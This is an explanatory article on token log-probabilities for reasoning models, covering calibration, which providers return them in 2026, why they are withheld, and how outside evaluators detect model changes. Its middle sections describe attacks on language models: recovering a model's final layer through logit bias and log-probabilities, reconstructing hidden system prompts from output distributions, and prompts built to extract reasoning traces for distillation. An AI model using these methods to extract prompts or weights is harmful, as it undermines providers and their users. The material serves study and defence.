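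It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, but its results for Llama 3.1 8B don't clearly support it. The calibration error rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with a little reasoning, then fell to 0.050 and 0.015 as the budget grew.

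### Confidence inside the trace

If the answer token comes too late to show any doubt, the tokens before it may still do so. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, built a method on this idea, DeepConf, which gives each position in the trace a confidence score based on its $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j)$$

The score is high when the model puts most of the probability on one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. In the bridge example, with all five tokens counted, the score is 4.39 for model B and 2.84 for model A. DeepConf averages the score over windows of up to 2,048 tokens and rates a trace by its lowest-scoring windows or by its last 2,048 tokens.

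The researchers generated 4,096 traces for each problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them. They compared a plain vote with a vote among the 10 per cent of traces that had the most confident endings, weighted by confidence. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions:

| Model and test | One trace | Vote of 512 | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
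| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The 99.9 per cent is the paper's headline result, but filtering lowered the same model's score on the other competition, HMMT. That set has only 30 problems, so the loss is about one problem, and DeepSeek-8B's gain is about four. A second version of DeepConf stops a trace as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold set from 16 complete traces. In the paper's tests, this version generated up to 84.7 per cent fewer tokens than full voting.

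*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) argues that the weakest-window score mostly measures how long a trace is. The audit used 500 problems, with 16 traces for each from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the harder problems, the score ranked right traces above wrong ones for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring the shorter trace reached 0.715. After a correction for length, the score was at chance on both sets of problems (0.486 and 0.520).

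Longer traces tend to have a lower minimum confidence even when nothing has gone wrong, because confidence drifts slowly and a longer trace gives it more chances to drift low. On the harder set, the minimum over the first 6,144 tokens of a trace was 0.74 lower than the minimum over the first 2,048. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' scores, which removes the drift, the difference was only 0.15. Stopping traces early based on their confidence also did no better than sampling fewer traces.

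This result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the harder problems had both right and wrong traces to compare. The correction for length wasn't applied to DeepConf's scores on the larger models. Still, anyone who reports a gain from confidence inside a trace should compare it with the gain from trace length, which can be measured without probabilities.

Branching from forks in a single greedy trace can also save computation. *Fork-Think with Confidence* matched ordinary voting this way with 7 to 30 per cent fewer tokens and 38 to 57 per cent less running time. But high entropy often doesn't mark a real fork. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the next step have high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning.

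*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) avoids the problem by sampling five answers after each step of a trace and measuring how much they disagree. In 221 of 300 traces, the disagreement fell at every step, and 68.8 per cent of those traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 46.8 per cent of the others. The method doesn't require token probabilities, but the tester must be able to read the trace and continue it.

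### When the trace is hidden too

Some commercial services withhold both the reasoning trace and the probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, users say that the company's reasoning models have never returned log-probabilities.

A tester can still repeat the question and count the answers, which recovers the overall probability almost as efficiently as before, but the count can't show where the disagreement comes from. One model might give A a probability of 0.99 after 60 per cent of its traces and B 0.99 after the others, while another finishes every trace undecided, with A at 0.60. Both produce the same count, but the first model goes wrong somewhere in its reasoning, at a step a developer could look for, while the second never reaches a conclusion.

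If the trace is visible, a tester without probabilities could look for that step by resampling. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a confidence estimate of this kind, which starts from the first part of a trace. If the trace is hidden, the tester can't do this, run the masking test, or check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Even if the service returned the answer's probability, that probability would be conditional on text that nobody outside the company can read.

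### Do they matter less for reasoning models and agents?

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final answer after one reasoning trace can be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling ten answers and counting how often each appears is usually more informative. A single probability can mislead even more when the answer is rare. If one trace in 1,000 leads to a harmful reply, and that reply has a probability of one in a million after every other trace, then the probability after an ordinary trace understates the overall risk by a factor of about 1,000. Detecting that risk requires sampling many traces or steering the model towards the rare ones.

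An agent may write a reasoning trace before each action, which means there are more traces to sum over. The toy customer-service agent from the first section chose its action without reasoning first, so a single request could reveal its 0.019 probability of denying a refund. If it reasoned first, it might deny the refund with near certainty after 2 per cent of its traces and almost never after the rest.

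But this argument applies only to the answer. The uncertainty that has disappeared there is still present in the trace, where the probabilities can help find forks and weak reasoning. The evidence for this use is mixed, as Mallappa's audit shows, and it comes from open-weight models solving problems with known answers, not from agents at work. An evaluator can also hold an agent's history and trace fixed and read how likely each next action is from that exact state, which is useful for comparing two versions of a model. Prompt scoring for memorised passages or contamination doesn't involve a trace, since the tester supplies the text.

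Developers also still find uses for the answer probabilities. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a fast model that learns from a slower one. The slower model reasons about each training question and then assigns probabilities to the options. The fast model learns to match those probabilities without seeing the reasoning trace. When the slower model's traces disagree on similar questions, the fast model therefore does best by predicting the average of the resulting probabilities. This kind of training could teach a model to give A a probability close to 0.60 in a single step, though the paper's method also trains the fast model towards the correct answer.

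## Which providers return token probabilities, and why do others withhold them?

A company can read every probability its own model computes, but everyone else depends on what the company's API returns. As of late 2026, the APIs for most of the leading commercial models return only text.

### From long lists to none

When Santurkar and colleagues ran their opinion polls in 2023, OpenAI returned up to 100 log-probabilities per position and AI21 Labs up to 10. OpenAI's interface then also had an "echo" option, which repeated the prompt in the reply. By combining it with log-probabilities, users could score the prompt itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues mention in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that OpenAI stopped allowing this combination in 2023. OpenAI probably made exceptions, because Zhang's team still scored book excerpts with a GPT-3 model for their 2024 paper.

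OpenAI's chat interface did not return log-probabilities at first, so Farquhar's team had to count GPT-4's answers instead. OpenAI added them in December 2023 and now returns them for up to 20 tokens per position. Google followed in 2025, when Dong announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers.

Access kept widening until reasoning models reversed the trend. In the OpenAI community forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message to expect from models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Log-probabilities came back with GPT-5.1, but only for requests that set the reasoning effort to "none", which switches reasoning off.

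Users in the same thread reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the sampled token but gave a server error when asked for two or more top tokens. One user later reported getting 20 from GPT-5.4, but said GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors looked like bugs to both the users who had the same problem and the sceptics, because the API has a separate message for requests it doesn't allow.

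Google's change was more abrupt. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews reports that requests which had worked until that day now failed, with a message saying the model didn't support log-probabilities. A second user had the same problem and said Gemini 2.5 had just stopped returning them too. The loss on Gemini 2.5 may have been temporary. By August 2026, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that log-probabilities worked perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models, and asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, but gave no reason.

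### Who returns what in late 2026

OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two never return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, with the same prices for ordinary input and output. Customers who upgraded to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore lost log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, has the "none" setting, according to OpenAI's model guide.

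The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, contains nothing about log-probabilities. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in a software directory, reports that the API rejects the "none" setting for that model. If the listing is right and the GPT-6 rule still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't return log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 Sol may or may not return them, since its two predecessors differ on this.

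Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API run on Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, top tokens and logit bias, and the log-probability field in the reply is always empty. Anthropic refers developers to Claude's native API for some other missing features, such as prompt caching and summaries of the model's reasoning, but not for log-probabilities.

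Older Grok models return up to 8 top tokens per position, according to xAI's *Chat Completions*, but Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore the request without returning an error. This is riskier than an error message because a program that asks Claude or a new Grok model for log-probabilities gets an ordinary reply, and if it fills the missing values with zeros, it records every token as certain.

The choice of host matters less for open-weight models, since users can run them themselves. DeepInfra, a hosting company, returns the log-probability of each generated token and up to 20 alternatives. Its documentation doesn't cover text that the user supplies, so scoring a prompt may still require running the model with software like vLLM. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists the sampling settings that have no effect while its models reason. Log-probabilities aren't on the list, but that doesn't establish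 that the company's API returns them.

| Provider and model | Log-probabilities | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably none | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Sol | Unclear | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the compatibility layer | None, request ignored | November 2026 |
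| Google: Gemini 3.X | None | August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | August 2026 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 and newer | None, request ignored | October 2026 |
| xAI: older Grok models | Up to 8 top tokens | October 2026 |
| DeepSeek: thinking mode | Unclear | August 2026 |
| DeepInfra: open-weight models | Up to 20 top tokens | November 2026 |

OpenAI also sells a narrower kind of probability through its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and became generally available on 22 October 2026. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026), a developer writes a question, such as whether a product in a photo has visible damage, and gets back a number like 0.9. The API can also pick from a list of actions, or calculate a severity score from the probabilities of several predefined grades. One request can hold 400 questions, and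 the price is $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

These numbers probably come from token probabilities, because the severity score resembles the digit-weighted average that researchers use for stated confidence. OpenAI's changelog doesn't explain the calculation. Customers can still test whether the numbers are calibrated if they run the API on photos they have already sorted.

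### How logits expose the final layer

Carlini and colleagues give the best-documented reason for caution. The formula for a logit is $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the text's list of numbers and $w_i$ is the token's list. The length of $h$ is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and the token lists together make up the final layer.

Take a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and leave out the constants $b_i$. Let the token lists be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts that produce the text lists (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1) then give these logits:

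| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt C | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Row C is twice row A minus row B. Any further prompt would also give a combination of A and B, because the four logits depend on only two numbers. Someone who saw only the logits could therefore find the width by counting the linearly independent rows.

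The same holds at full size. With a width of $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the logits are

$$z = Wh$$

where $W$ is the final layer, a table with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. A list of 100,000 logits looks as if it could vary in 100,000 directions. If the width is 4,096, it can vary in only 4,096, and every list after that many independent ones adds nothing new. Log-probabilities give away almost as much as logits, because at temperature 1 softmax subtracts the same number from every logit at a position and leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged.

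The logits also reveal most of what there is to know about $W$. In the toy, token 3's logit is always the sum of the logits for tokens 1 and 2, so its list must be the sum of theirs. But doubling the first number in every token list and halving the first number in every text list would produce exactly the same logits. In general, for any invertible table $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so an outsider can recover $WG$ but can't tell which $G$ is involved.

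Carlini's team spent under $20 to recover, in this sense, the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. No API gave them complete logits, so they used logit bias, which can move a token onto a short list that would otherwise omit it. The attack was about ten times cheaper when they could use log-probabilities along with logit bias. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team told them about the attack.

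How much damage this does is debatable. The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the open-weight Llama 3 70B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, it holds about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Nobody could run the model with those alone. But the width helps outsiders estimate a model's size, which companies often keep secret.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

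Companies that build on a language model usually give it instructions that their customers can't see. These instructions affect every output distribution, including the probabilities of tokens that are never sampled. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant has a hidden instruction not to mention a rival called Seaview. If a guest asks where else to stay, the instruction might raise the probability of "Sea" as the next token from 0.00001 to 0.002. The guest will almost never see the word, but someone who could compare the two probabilities would see that it had become 200 times as likely.

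Morris and colleagues, in *Language Model Inversion*, trained a second language model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the target model's full output distribution at one position after the prompt. With Llama 2 7B as the target, the second model recovered 27 per cent of prompts word for word.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the distributions from several positions in a row. That would normally be too much data to handle, but the low-dimensional structure described above, which also exposes the model's width, lets an attacker compress it without loss. For Llama 2 7B, about 4,096 numbers per position can replace 32,000. The method recovered the exact prompt two to three and a half times as often as earlier methods, and in one case the rate rose from 17 to 60 per cent.

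Protecting hidden prompts is a weaker reason for withholding log-probabilities from developers than it may seem. A developer who calls an API directly has usually written the system prompt, so the only instructions left to recover are any that the provider added. The risk arises mainly when the developer's product passes the log-probabilities on to its own users. Hidden prompts also leak through text, sometimes because a user asks the model to repeat its instructions.

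### Copying a model from its outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard way to make small, cheap models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission.

Probabilities make better training material than text. If model A from the bridge example is the teacher, a single sampled "Yes" pushes the student towards "Yes" without showing that "No" was almost as likely. The output distribution gives both probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean measured the benefit for a speech recogniser in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A network trained on 3 per cent of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5 per cent of test examples correctly. Accuracy rose to 57.0 per cent when the training targets for that 3 per cent were probabilities from a model that had seen all the data, close to the 58.9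 per cent of a network trained on all the data.

But the complaints companies made in 2026 were about text, especially reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the same month that it had found more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its reasoning traces.

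If Anthropic's account is right, withholding log-probabilities doesn't prevent large-scale copying, since Claude's API doesn't return any. Withholding them may still make copying slower or more expensive, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to say by how much. The gain from a speech network in 2015 is a poor guide to a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

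None of the provider documents behind the table explains why a provider withholds log-probabilities. Google's forum reply confirms only that the limit is deliberate, and OpenAI's error message only states a rule. Any cause given for the server errors on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is a guess, because OpenAI did not explain them in the thread.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing about a specific attack from Carlini's team, which is the closest thing to a documented reason for withholding log-probabilities. The attack explains limits on using logit bias and log-probabilities together, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's current rule very well. GPT-6 Luna presumably has the same final layer whether it reasons or not, so log-probabilities would expose that layer just as much with reasoning off as with reasoning on.

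A wish to protect the reasoning fits the rule better. Log-probabilities for the tokens of a reasoning trace would reveal the trace, which OpenAI hides. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the trace among the reasons for hiding it. OpenAI could still return log-probabilities for the visible answer alone. I infer that it may leave them out because competitors would most like to copy answers written after reasoning, or because probabilities so close to 1 would mislead customers.

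Other companies make different choices about what to withhold. xAI's API reference includes a field for the reasoning trace, even though requests for log-probabilities have no effect on its newer models. DeepSeek also returns the trace.

Companies may also withhold log-probabilities simply because they want to support fewer options and run reasoning models at the settings they tested. Log-probabilities are disappearing along with other controls that have little to do with leaks. OpenAI bars custom temperature and top-p values whenever reasoning is on, according to its guide, and DeepSeek's thinking mode ignores both. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Anthropic hints at another motive for its own limits by warning that text generated at other settings might not carry its watermark, a hidden pattern that marks the text as Claude's.

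### Less drastic limits

A provider that worries about leaks could still return something, and the options differ in which leak they stop.

Returning only a short list of log-probabilities protects the final layer well. Log-probabilities for the same 20 tokens can vary in at most 20 dimensions, however many prompts an attacker tries, so they can't reveal a hidden width of several thousand. The attacker would have to combine lists of different tokens, which is much harder without logit bias. But for distillation, 20 tokens are nearly as useful as the whole vocabulary, because they usually hold almost all of the probability. A short list can also expose a hidden prompt if it includes a revealing word.

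Rounding would do little harm to honest users. If a provider rounded every log-probability to the nearest 0.1, no probability would be off by more than about 5 per cent of its value. Model A's "No" would go from 0.44 to 0.45. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, a reported 0.001 would still be as precise as an estimate from about 1.2 million samples. But rounding would hide the small shifts that Chauvin's team use to detect a changed model. It would also only blur the pattern in the logits, so the provider would have to test how much rounding is enough. Carlini and colleagues list adding noise as a possible defence, but warn that too much would make the outputs less useful.

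Quotas can limit theft without blocking testing because theft takes far more queries. A final layer of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000 contains about 410 million numbers. At 20 numbers per list, collecting that many takes at least 20 million lists, while an evaluator with a 400-question benchmark needs 400. A per-account quota is easier to get around because requests can be spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic describes average fewer than 700 per fraudulent account, well within what a legitimate evaluator might need.

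Vetted access deals with that problem by checking who the users are. OpenAI already does this for other sensitive products. According to its changelog, organisations need separate approval for Daybreak Red, which gives access to models for security testing, and for GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research. The company may already have the software to restrict log-probabilities in the same way. A message quoted in the GPT-5.2 thread, "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", suggests that OpenAI can set the permission for each account or model.

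The Decisions API suggests another compromise, in which the provider returns the probability of an answer rather than a token. If a yes-or-no probability comes from two answer tokens, it depends only on the gap between their logits. In the toy model, the gap between tokens 1 and 2 is 1 for prompt A, −2 for prompt B and 4 for prompt C. More prompts would only lengthen this single column of gaps, which would still give no evidence of the width. So far, OpenAI offers this only for GPT-6 Luna, which already returns log-probabilities when its reasoning is off.

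## What do outside evaluators lose, and what can they still measure?

Many outside evaluators use the same APIs as ordinary customers. When a provider stops returning log-probabilities, these evaluators have only the sampled text to work with.

| Measurement | With token probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a text the evaluator supplies, to test for membership or contamination | One pass per text | Impossible on most APIs |
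| The probability of a named word that appears once in a million replies | Sums over a modest number of replies | Impossible in practice |
| Importance sampling for rare replies | 10 to 20 times fewer replies in one study | Impossible, because the correction needs the probabilities |
| The probability of a short answer given without reasoning | One request | Dearer: hundreds or thousands of requests |
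| A benchmark score with little sampling noise | One request per question | Dearer: about ten answers per question |
| Finding the token where an answer could have changed course | Resampling only at likely forks | Dearer: resampling everywhere, if the API allows it |
| Detecting a small change to the model | A few one-token requests | Dearer, and sometimes impossible |
| How often a model refuses | Sampling | Survives |
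| How often a reasoning model reaches each answer | Sampling | Survives |
| Doubt about the meaning of a sentence-length answer | Ten samples | Survives |

An evaluator can still roughly score a supplied text if the API lets the user write the start of the model's reply. The evaluator enters the text up to some position, samples the next token many times and counts how often it matches the real one. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025), which tests whether a particular model wrote a text, suggests estimating probabilities by sampling for closed models such as Claude. In most of its settings, 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as exact probabilities.

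If an evaluator needs 1,000 draws at every position, a 500-token text takes 500,000 requests. Estimating probabilities from draws would also affect membership tests more than Radvand's test, because membership tests depend on the least likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.002, like "porridge" in the earlier example, has a 14 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 draws. Its estimated probability would then be zero, which has no finite logarithm.

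### The price of a 1 per cent behaviour

Measuring a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of replies to within 10 per cent relative error takes 9,900 replies. The cost depends on the price per token and on how much the model writes. Chauvin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Cheaper models cost far less. The average was $0.38 and $1.20 for the endpoints monitored by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. With a 200-token prompt, the bill is:

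| What the evaluator does | At $0.38 and $1.20 | At $3 and $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one token's probability once | $0.0001 | $0.0006 |
| Counts that token in 9,900 one-token replies | $0.76 | $6.06 |
| Judges 9,900 replies of 300 tokens | $4.32 | $41.58 |
| Judges 9,900 such replies, each after a 5,000-token reasoning trace | $63.72 | $635.58 |

An evaluator can read a behaviour's probability only if one known token identifies the behaviour and the model doesn't reason first. To measure refusals or harmful advice, the evaluator has to sample whole replies, even with access to token probabilities.

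A small research group could afford even the highest of these bills for a single prompt, but safety tests use many prompts. Repeating the measurement for all 313 harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used would cost about $13,000 at the higher price, or $199,000 with the reasoning traces. An evaluator who only needs an average over all the requests can spread the 9,900 replies across them and pay the single-prompt price, but won't learn which requests are dangerous.

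More samples also can't correct bias in how replies are judged. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 adds an error as large as the sampling error that remains after the extra samples.

### Settings that get in the way

Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one completion per request, so the evaluator has to send the prompt 9,900 times. At $3 per million input tokens, the input costs only $6 of the $42 for a 200-token prompt, but $594 for an agent with a 20,000-token history. That $594 would fall to $0.06 if a provider returned all the completions to one request and charged for the prompt once. Prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has recently processed, can reduce the input cost, but it isn't available through the compatibility layer.

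Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the layer reduces any higher value to 1. Evaluators can still count replies, because replies at temperature 1 follow the model's own distribution. But they can't use the best text-only test for model changes, which needs a temperature close to zero.

The fixed top-p value of 0.99 matters more for near misses. If the toy customer-service agent's three most likely actions were all needed to reach 0.99 and had a total probability of 0.992, the agent would never deny the request, even though denial had the remaining 0.008. So an evaluator who sees no denials in 9 million replies can't conclude that the model gives them a negligible probability.

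OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-5.6's replies for cyber and biological misuse as the model writes them. They may block or delay a reply, and OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. The measured rate of harmful replies therefore depends on both the model and the classifiers. That rate is the relevant one for ordinary use, but it may badly understate how often the model would give harmful replies if someone found a way past the classifiers.

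A higher minimum for output tokens can also make monitoring more expensive. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, now had to allow at least 16 output tokens. OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one. If each reply used all 16 tokens, the output for 9,900 replies would cost $1.90 instead of $0.12. That is a small expense for one test, but it adds up when someone monitors hundreds of endpoints every hour.

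### How good are the substitutes?

Repeated sampling is the only substitute that estimates the same quantity as a token probability, but it works poorly for rare events. The other substitutes require fewer resources because they measure something else.

An evaluator can ask any model for its confidence level in a single request. Katz cites research showing that stated confidence often diverges from the token probabilities, and the comparisons described earlier show that either can be the better guide to errors. But stated confidence concerns whether an answer is right, so it can't show that "No" had a probability of 0.44, or that one reply in 10,000 would be harmful. An evaluator could ask the model how often it would give a harmful reply, but would have to sample thousands of replies to check the figure.

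Agreement among ten sampled answers is often the best signal for reasoning models, but it usually misses rare behaviour. A reply that occurs 1 per cent of the time has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten samples.

An evaluator could instead read the probabilities of an open-weight model, but there is evidence against assuming that the closed model's are similar. The best I know of is a 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, who looked for very short prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost tied. When two providers served the same model, a near-tie on one made a near-tie on the other more likely, with an odds ratio of 2.40 (1 would mean no relationship). For different models the ratio was 1.07, so one model's near-ties gave almost no information about another's. The prompts were single random tokens, and models may well agree more on ordinary questions, but an evaluator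 would have to show that before using one model in place of another.

Knowing that two models belong to the same family isn't enough to tell how similar they are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used only generated text to estimate how far apart 13 models were from one another. Models from the same family were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size from other families, but some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart.

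Open-weight models are more useful for testing a method than for replacing measurements of a closed model. Farquhar's team used them to check that counting answers could stand in for the probabilities that GPT-4 didn't return. Applying the method to GPT-4 assumes that it works there too, which is much safer than assuming that GPT-4's probabilities match an open-weight model's.

### Is it still the same model?

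Any test result applies only to the model that produced it, and users can't see when a provider changes that model. The provider might fine-tune it, rewrite its system prompt or quantise it, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits to save money. Changes can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

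An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can use probability tracking, a 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues. It averages the readings from each of two dates and computes the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. It then shuffles the readings between the dates many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

Gao and colleagues' test, also called Model Equality Testing, needs only text. It collects replies to the same prompts from two sources and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are the average matches within each source and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average match between them, the distance is:

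$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

In the bridge example, two one-token replies match 45 per cent of the time if both come from model A, 96 per cent if both come from model B, and 50 per cent if one comes from each. The distance is 0.45 + 0.96 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.41. For two copies of the same model, it would be zero apart from sampling noise.

In simulations with 25 prompts, an average of ten replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4 per cent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When one model was swapped for another, power was 100 per cent except within the Llama family, where it fell to about 75 per cent for some pairs.

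Subtle changes are harder to detect without token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues deleted growing shares of a model's weights to find the smallest deletion each method could reliably detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Probability tracking detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, the smallest share they tried. The smallest detectable share was one in 16 for a test of accuracy on algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

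#### A near tie as an alarm

The same group's 2026 test narrows this gap without using probabilities. It samples at a temperature close to zero, where a tiny difference between two logits has a huge effect on which token is chosen. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a small update raises one logit by 0.125. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities go from 0.50 each to about 0.53 and 0.47, and an evaluator would need roughly 2,000 draws from each version for that difference to reach two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.01, the favoured token becomes about 270,000 times as likely as the other, so the model goes from choosing each token half the time to almost always choosing the favoured one.

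The evaluator finds such prompts by sending very short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding makes them fairly common. In the main set-up, the evaluator records 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later draws three more from each. If the ties are even and nothing has changed, all three draws on one prompt will match a quarter of the time, and this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

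These are the results for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Access | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tracking (2025 benchmark) | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing (2025 benchmark) | Text, temperature 1 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Near-tie test (2026 benchmark) | Text, lowest temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing (2026 benchmark) | Text, temperature 0 | 0.61 | $2.20 |
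| Model Equality Testing (2026 benchmark) | Text, temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |

The 2026 benchmark has more models and a wider range of changes, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable. When the researchers ran both methods on the 2026 benchmark, probability tracking still did slightly better than the near-tie test. But a text-only test now comes close for about $2 a year, which weakens the argument that only log-probabilities make continuous monitoring affordable.

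It also worked on real services, detecting eight lasting changes over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints. One was at the hosting company Together AI, whose public changelog confirms that it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

The test doesn't suit the models where it is most needed. Recent Claude models don't allow the low temperature it requires, and neither do OpenAI's GPT-6 models when they reason. The test also failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the service hid the reasoning trace, and with it the first token the model wrote. For the leading closed models, evaluators are mostly left with tests at temperature 1, which can detect when a model has been replaced with a different one but are likely to miss a small update.

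#### Catching a dishonest or careless host

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them, at less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity served another model. Its replies varied less than the original's, and a lower temperature or a similar setting could also have that effect. (One of the paper's authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that he didn't share the work with Together before publication.)

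The test can also check closed models if the auditor has an official endpoint for comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, replies from the models labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both a maths benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify a service as honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent.

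A host could make itself harder to catch by swapping the model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, targets this case. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, runs a local copy and scores each reply with it:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the log-probability. A high score means the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce the reply. Min-K%++ makes the same comparison one token at a time.

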